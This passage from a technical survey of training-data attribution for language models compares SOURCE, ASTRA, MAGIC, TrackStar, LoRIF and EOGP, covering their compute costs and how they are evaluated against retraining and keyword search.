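SOURCE takes more compute than influence functions, in proportion to the number of checkpoints, because each checkpoint needs its own EK-FAC fit and pass over the training gradients. Scanning a billion tokens on Llama3-8B would take 177 GPU-hours with EK-FAC and about 1,060 with SOURCE using six checkpoints. The faster version of SOURCE first averages the weights within each segment, so it needs only three fits and three passes.

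SOURCE also requires saved checkpoints, learning rates and step counts. When only a model's final weights are available, Bae and colleagues recommend TRAK or influence functions instead. They also warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically during the pretraining of a large transformer, which would require more segments and more computation. Their GPT-2 test covered only fine-tuning, so SOURCE's performance on pretraining remains an open question.

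### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

A less demanding approach to two-stage training needs only the weights at the end of each stage. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended the influence formula from a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* adapts the idea to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the weights. It treats fine-tuning as if it included a penalty, of strength α, for moving away from the pretrained weights. The score becomes

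qᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g

with one Hessian for fine-tuning and one for pretraining, both replaced in practice by damped EK-FAC approximations.

This resembles SOURCE in how it treats curvature. Under the penalty, fine-tuning retains a fraction α/(σ + α) of any change to the pretrained weights in a direction with curvature σ. This fraction is a constant multiple of the first inverse in the formula. Like SOURCE's factor exp(−ηKσ), it is near 1 for low curvature and falls towards 0 for high curvature, though more slowly. But the actual training used no such penalty. To support assuming one, the paper reports that in the two pairs of models measured, fine-tuning moved the weights by no more than 8% of their length as a vector.

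The evidence for the method is thin. The researchers asked BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, factual questions and checked whether the highest-scoring sentences stated the facts. The two-stage score beat the ordinary influence function when damping was small, but its retrieval was far from perfect. The model also may not have learned a fact from the sentence that states it.

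The largest trial was a case study of dolly-v2-3b, which has about 3 billion weights. The model answered "China" when asked where fortune cookies originated. The top-ranked Wikipedia article said they are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century. A text-similarity search had already narrowed the candidates, so an article about fortune cookies was likely to come up regardless of the influence scores. The researchers did not compare their method with SOURCE because they had no implementation of it.

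### ASTRA: a more accurate inverse

SOURCE removes an error in the influence formula but keeps EK-FAC's errors in approximating the Hessian. Wang and colleagues addressed these errors in 2025 with ASTRA, which solves for the inverse iteratively, as LiSSA did, and uses EK-FAC to speed up the iteration.

The aim is to find the vector x that satisfies (G + λI) x = q, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and q is the query gradient. The plain iteration starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

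x ← x − α [(G + λI) x − q]

Along an eigenvector with curvature σ, each pass removes a fraction α(σ + λ) of the remaining error. The step size α must stay below 1/(σ + λ) for the largest σ, or the iteration may diverge. If the largest curvature is 100, α can be about 0.01. In a direction where σ + λ is 0.01, each pass then removes only 0.01% of the remaining error, so removing 90% would take about 23,000 passes.

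Stopping early, after J passes, has almost the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, by the same geometric series that gives SOURCE its 1/(ηK). The damping is then far larger than the user intended, and it suppresses the low-curvature directions that matter for accuracy.

ASTRA multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's damped inverse, so the error shrinks at more similar rates in all directions. If EK-FAC were exact, a single pass with α = 1 would give the answer. Because it is approximate, ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution and uses further passes to remove the error. It usually converged in fewer than 200 passes. One step size worked on all four tasks used to compare the two iterations, whereas the plain iteration needed retuning for each.

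ASTRA's influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several training runs often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on the ResNet-9 classifier, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. ResNet-9 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, and EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for such layers. These assumptions probably also explain why SOURCE, which relied on EK-FAC, did poorly on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also improved SOURCE in most settings by applying ASTRA to it.

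These comparisons are fairer than those in the SOURCE paper because both versions of the influence function used the damping that SOURCE implies. The improvement therefore comes from the better inverse. Averaging also helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, plausibly because it cancels errors that vary from run to run, while EK-FAC's error is much the same every time.

The extra passes add little computation to a search through the training data, but ASTRA still needs the full scan of training gradients that LoGra was designed to avoid.

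### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) returned to exact unrolling. It fixes all randomness in a training run, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, and gives each example a weight of 1 in the loss. The query output is then a deterministic function of these example weights. MAGIC computes the gradient of this function, which contains the exact influence of every training example on that query.

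It does so with an algorithm called REPLAY, which works backwards from the end of training, beginning with the query gradient at the final weights. At each step, REPLAY reloads the model state and the batch, calculates how much each example in the batch contributed through that step, and updates the vector it carries to the previous step. Working backwards makes this practical because one vector per query is enough for all the training examples, whereas working forwards would take one vector per training example. The number of states REPLAY stores grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and it recomputes the others when it needs them.

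When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect. Its LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, its LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC scores were off by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because a gradient describes only small changes well.

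MAGIC's 0.96 isn't comparable with SOURCE's 0.46. SOURCE was tested on predicting the average result of retraining on half the data with fresh random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and data order, and MAGIC on predicting one run with the same seeds and 99% of the data. EK-FAC and TRAK were at a disadvantage in the MAGIC tests because they use the trained weights but not the order of the data or the path that training took. The Gemma test also trained only LoRA's add-on matrices. Still, the result shows that a first-order estimate can be nearly exact if it is computed without approximation, so the poor scores of earlier methods in this setting come from their approximations.

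MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as a training run for each query. On CIFAR-10, a query took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom put TRAK and EK-FAC at 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But MAGIC's compute grows with each query, while theirs stays about the same however many there are. A thousand queries would take MAGIC as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The only saving is that a single gradient predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out. Most researchers could not afford even one query for a pretrained model that cost millions of dollars to train.

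MAGIC also requires training to be smooth: a small change in an example's weight must not change the gradient abruptly. Many standard training set-ups aren't smooth, and finding a variant that is can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't estimate the influence of the data used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether the estimates are valid depends on the training recipe. It also reports that the numbers in REPLAY can overflow over a full run, because REPLAY carries its vector back through all the steps without rescaling it.

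### One training run or the average of many?

SOURCE and MAGIC differ in what they predict as well as in method. SOURCE predicts the average outcome over training seeds, while MAGIC predicts the outcome of a single run. Ilyas and Engstrom argue for the single run because people usually ask about a particular model, and a method that predicts only the average can't explain why that model differs from another trained on the same data. They add that a perfect single-run method could also predict the average, by taking the mean of its predictions over many seeds, but single-run predictions can't be recovered from an average.

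Bae and colleagues prefer the average because an example's effect on any one run may be noisy and specific to that run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the average leaves out too much, because a dataset determines a distribution of models and attribution should predict how that distribution changes. Suppose that removing an example raises the query output in half of all runs and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. The mean doesn't change, so the example would appear irrelevant under the usual LDS, which scores only predicted means. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such cases in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They identified images that mainly affected the spread of the output, and retraining without those images changed the spread as predicted.

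They also argue that the poor results on removing a single example come from noise between runs rather than a failure of influence functions. If outputs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example shifts their mean by 0.001, then measuring the shift to within half its size takes about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Fixing the seeds removes this noise, so a single retraining is enough.

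The right target depends on the use. The average or the distribution is better for deciding what to leave out of the next training run, because that run will have new seeds and probably other changes. MAGIC's target fits better when someone wants to know why a deployed model gave a certain answer, since there is only one run to explain. Even then, MAGIC only predicts what would have happened if the example had been given no weight and every other example had kept its exact place in the order. An influence that disappears when the data are reshuffled is a weak basis for crediting or blaming whoever wrote the text. Averaging over ten seeds would guard against relying on such an influence, but it would take the compute of 30 to 50 training runs for every query.

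## Smaller gradient stores and head-to-head tests, late 2024 to 2026

Each MAGIC query takes as much compute as several training runs, so running many queries on a large model still depends on stored gradients. Since late 2024, researchers have extended these stores to cover more of the training data and fitted more of each gradient into the same storage space. They have also begun to test the methods against each other, although retraining large models remains infeasible.

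### Covering a whole pretraining corpus

LoGra's largest test searched a billion tokens, a tiny part of Llama 3's training data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained their own model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text and searched all 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, uses the same two-sided projection as LoGra but keeps only 65,536 numbers per passage for the whole model. The store is 87 TB, or about 240 KB per passage, compared with 1.8 MB in LoGra's Llama test.

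TrackStar transforms every gradient g, whether from a query or a training passage, into

R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

and scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between the two results. V holds a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the optimizer already keeps during training. Dividing by √V stops a few weights with habitually large gradients from dominating the score, and it does so before the projection P mixes all the weights together. R stands in for the Hessian, like LoGra's projected Fisher matrix. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, like the normalised score that LoGra used.

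Unlike LoGra's matrix, R is computed from the gradients of the queries as well as the training passages, with 90% or more of the weight on the queries. The queries were facts in fixed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and when R was computed from training passages alone, the top passages tended to resemble the template. Adding the query gradients to R reduces the weight of whatever all the queries share.

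### Keeping more of each gradient

LoGra becomes more accurate as the projection grows, but four times as many numbers per layer take four times the disk space and require a matrix with 16 times as many entries. LoRIF, by Li and colleagues, reduces both. A layer's projected gradient is a small matrix, say 64 by 64. LoRIF approximates it by the product of one column and one row, so it stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Increasing the projected gradient to 128 by 128 then only doubles the storage.

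Storing one column and one row per layer is a crude approximation that captures only 30 to 38% of the gradient's squared length on GPT-2. But for a given amount of disk space, a rough version of a large projection predicts the results of retraining better than an exact copy of a small one. Users with more space can store several columns and rows per layer.

LoRIF also avoids forming the full curvature matrix, which for some GPT-2 layers would take up more than 80 GB at the largest projection. It finds the r eigenvectors vᵢ with the highest curvature σᵢ and uses

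inverse ≈ (1/λ) [I − Σᵢ σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ) vᵢvᵢᵀ]

where the sum runs over those r eigenvectors. In all other directions the formula treats the curvature as zero, which does little harm if it is small compared with the damping λ.

In September 2026, Heo and colleagues worked out which k numbers to store when future queries are unknown. Multiplying the training and query gradients by H^(−1/2), where H is the damped curvature matrix, turns influence into an ordinary dot product. They proved that the best linear choice is then the top k principal components of the transformed training gradients. "Best" means the smallest average squared error when each training example is paired with the worst possible query of limited size.

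PCA on full gradients is impossible for a large model, so EOGP works in two steps. It first keeps the EK-FAC eigenvectors with the largest corrected eigenvalues, 262,144 per layer in the larger tests. It then runs PCA within the space they span to find a much smaller set of directions, often 2,048. The second step is useful because EK-FAC takes its eigenvectors from K-FAC, and these may not line up with the main directions of the training gradients.

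EOGP then stores only the sign of each coordinate and, for each layer, the coordinates' average size. For a training gradient with coordinates 3, −1, 2 and −2, it stores the signs +, −, +, − and the average size 2. If a query has coordinates 1, 0.5, −1 and 2, the exact dot product is −3.5 and the estimate is −5. With thousands of coordinates, such errors partly cancel. On GPT-2, scores from one-bit and 16-bit coordinates had a correlation of about 0.9. With LoGra's random projections, the same rounding reduced the correlation to 0.09 in the largest store tested.

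### Tests against retraining

Li and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 and a large collection of Wikipedia text. They computed the LDS from 100 random halves of the data, with five retrained models for each half, and timed a batch of 487 queries:

| Method | LDS | Gradient store | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | none | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
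| LoGra, largest | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar, largest | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |

At the medium and small sizes, LoRIF roughly matches LoGra with about a ninth of the storage. At the largest size it is more accurate but slower, and it takes 6 hours to prepare, compared with 37 minutes for LoGra. Li and colleagues also stored the large projection without the column-and-row approximation. This raised the LDS to 0.388, almost level with EK-FAC, but increased the store to 2,298 GiB. A large enough projection can therefore preserve nearly all of EK-FAC's accuracy, but it is difficult to store.

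TrackStar's low score may be partly due to the test. The LDS adds up the scores of half the training passages, but TrackStar discards gradient lengths, which help determine how much each passage contributes to that sum.

Li and colleagues also tested single removals, which noise between runs usually makes impractical. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 sequences, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in all. Runs with the same seed shared the same starting weights and data order. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGra's. Both are well above zero, but a sequence matters far more among 1,024 than it would in a pretraining corpus.

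The gap between the two methods almost disappeared in a removal test on the full dataset with ten queries. Deleting the quarter of the data that each method ranked highest raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the query text, by 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGra. When only the top 128 sequences were deleted, LoGra led by less than the uncertainty. Someone who only wants to read the most influential passages may benefit little from LoRIF's higher LDS, though its smaller store would still help.

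EOGP did better than both in Heo and colleagues' own test, which used GPT-2 and a smaller Wikipedia collection. With 96 KB per passage, it had a higher LDS than LoGra, LoRIF or GraSS (an earlier method based on sparse projections) had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to K-FAC on uncompressed gradients, which take up 162 MB each. Deleting its top-ranked passages also did more damage. But the comparison may understate LoRIF's performance, because Heo and colleagues wrote their own version of it and gave it 256 curvature directions, while the versions in the table above used 2,048 to 16,384.

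*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different set of methods on GPT-2. It describes an open-source library of the same name, which includes the first public implementations of TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. Across 400 retrained models, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. TrackStar kept only 1,024 numbers per layer in this test, while EK-FAC used full gradients.

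EK-FAC scores 0.257 in one paper and 0.394 in another, on the same model and the same kind of text. Li and colleagues averaged five models per subset, which removes noise that no method could predict. Quirke and colleagues followed the training set-up of the MAGIC paper. Dataset size, the share of data removed and the damping can also change the score. An LDS therefore means little outside its own test. For example, SOURCE scored well above EK-FAC when both were run on the same test, even though its score of 0.387 is lower than the 0.394 EK-FAC scored on a different test.

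The same problem makes it hard to compare LoGra with SOURCE. Their original papers did not test them against each other, and the later tests each left one out. SOURCE scored above EK-FAC in the test by Quirke and colleagues, while LoGra scored below EK-FAC in the test by Li and colleagues. SOURCE is therefore probably more accurate than LoGra, but this inference combines results from different experiments.

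### Substitutes for retraining

For larger models, Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how much the probability of the query's answer rises. They average the increase over the top ten passages and all queries. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar scored 0.90%, LoGra's combination of corrections 0.85% and TRAK −0.02%. Normalising the gradients made the biggest difference, raising the score of a plain dot product from 0.35% to 0.65%.

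The tail-patch score is an easier target for gradient methods than retraining. A small step of ordinary gradient descent on a passage lowers the query's loss by about η qᵀg, the learning rate times the dot product of the query's and passage's gradients. The score therefore mostly reflects whether these gradients point the same way at the final weights, which is close to what gradient methods already compute. It does not measure how the model would have turned out without the passage, as retraining does. If the model learned from a passage early in training, that passage may have almost no gradient left by the end, so one more step on it would change little.

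Some evidence suggests that the score is still useful for ranking gradient methods. In Li and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, it rose almost in line with the LDS across methods and settings. The main exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients.

Li and colleagues then used the score on two openly released models and their fine-tuning data. On OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million examples, LoRIF scored 0.99% with a 647 GiB store, and LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. A smaller LoRIF store of 81 GiB scored 0.50% and answered 1,000 queries in 36 seconds, while LoGra took 782 seconds. On Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples, LoRIF scored 0.39%, again with a smaller store, and LoGra scored 0.18%. These figures are not comparable with TrackStar's, because Li and colleagues took one step on the top 8 or 48 examples together and tuned the learning rate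 by hand.

Building the gradient store took much longer than querying it. On two H200 GPUs, building the store for Apertus-70B took 180 hours with LoGra and 200 hours with the more accurate version of LoRIF. That version answers queries faster, but at the measured speeds it would need to answer about 295,000 of them to make up for the extra 20 hours.

Heo and colleagues used another substitute, agreement with EK-FAC. They computed uncompressed EK-FAC scores for 1,000 candidate examples and 100 queries, and checked how closely each compressed method reproduced the rankings. On GPT-2, where they could also retrain, they compared this agreement with the LDS across 28 combinations of method and store size. The correlation was 0.95 for agreement on EK-FAC's top 20 examples and 0.84 for agreement on the whole ranking.

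By this measure, EOGP beat the other compressed methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. With less than 16 KB per example, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. On the 32-billion-weight model, a typical setting stores 116 KB per example, compared with 62 GB for the full gradient. The PCA matrices add 481 GB, but all examples share them.

Agreement with EK-FAC cannot show that a method is better than EK-FAC, since EK-FAC gets a perfect score by definition. SOURCE would score lower wherever it disagreed with EK-FAC, even where SOURCE was right. The measure might also favour EOGP, which uses EK-FAC's eigenvectors. Heo and colleagues checked this by giving LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC curvature, and EOGP still scored well above both. Searching 1,000 candidates is also much easier than searching a pretraining corpus, where even a small rate of false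 matches could fill the top of the list.

EOGP's storage would be manageable for the 365 million passages that TrackStar searched, at about 42 TB in the 32-billion-weight setting. Computing the gradients would be harder, taking about 25,000 hours on one B200 GPU at the measured 0.247 seconds per example.

### Influence, relevance and keyword search

None of these measures shows whether the retrieved passages contain what a person would expect. Chang and colleagues tested this for facts, comparing TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the language model, but in the full web corpus it placed a passage supporting the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

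The order reversed on the tail-patch score, with TrackStar at 2.11% and BM25 at 0.83%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. For a question about a man's native language, TrackStar's top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. This explanation is plausible, but the tail-patch score favours gradient methods, so TrackStar's higher score is weak evidence against BM25. Some of TrackStar's results were plainly noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was formed, its top passage advertised a podcast about comics and games.

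In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish which sentences should be retrieved. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the queries that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, so the removed sentences had made the difference. Then they counted how many of the top ten retrieved sentences had been removed.

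They tested K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, and left out SOURCE and MAGIC because these scale poorly to many queries. To isolate the pattern, they ranked each training sentence by its influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Precision in the top ten reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about 50% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, precision was at most 35%.

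K-FAC was the most consistent method. It did best on all four grammatical patterns and came close to TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was generally the weakest. However, Sindlinger and colleagues tested slightly modified methods, with K-FAC working on compressed gradients and TrackStar lacking its optimizer correction. They also used a single training seed.

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives because subtracting the score for "herself" from the score for "himself" turns the task into a search for one word. The same subtraction hurt BM25 on facts, because the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names to search for, so any sentence about France would match. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

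Low precision does not always mean the influence estimates were wrong. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences had lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models evidently learned many answers from other text. But about a fifth of the retrieved sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

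The format of answers causes a similar problem in fine-tuning data. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data. Gradients from different benchmarks in similar formats had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after correction for noise, compared with about zero for gradients from the same benchmark in different kinds of format. The pattern held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights.

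It also appeared in data that LESS, a gradient-based selection method, picked for fine-tuning. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict. These examples may improve the test score because a model has to learn to answer with a letter, so their selection does not show that they teach the subject matter.

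Kim and colleagues measured only plain gradient similarity, so their result may not carry over to methods that correct for curvature. TrackStar includes query gradients in R to address a closely related problem, the shared template. In the Wikipedia search, this change raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten from 41% to 50%, still well below BM25's 77%.
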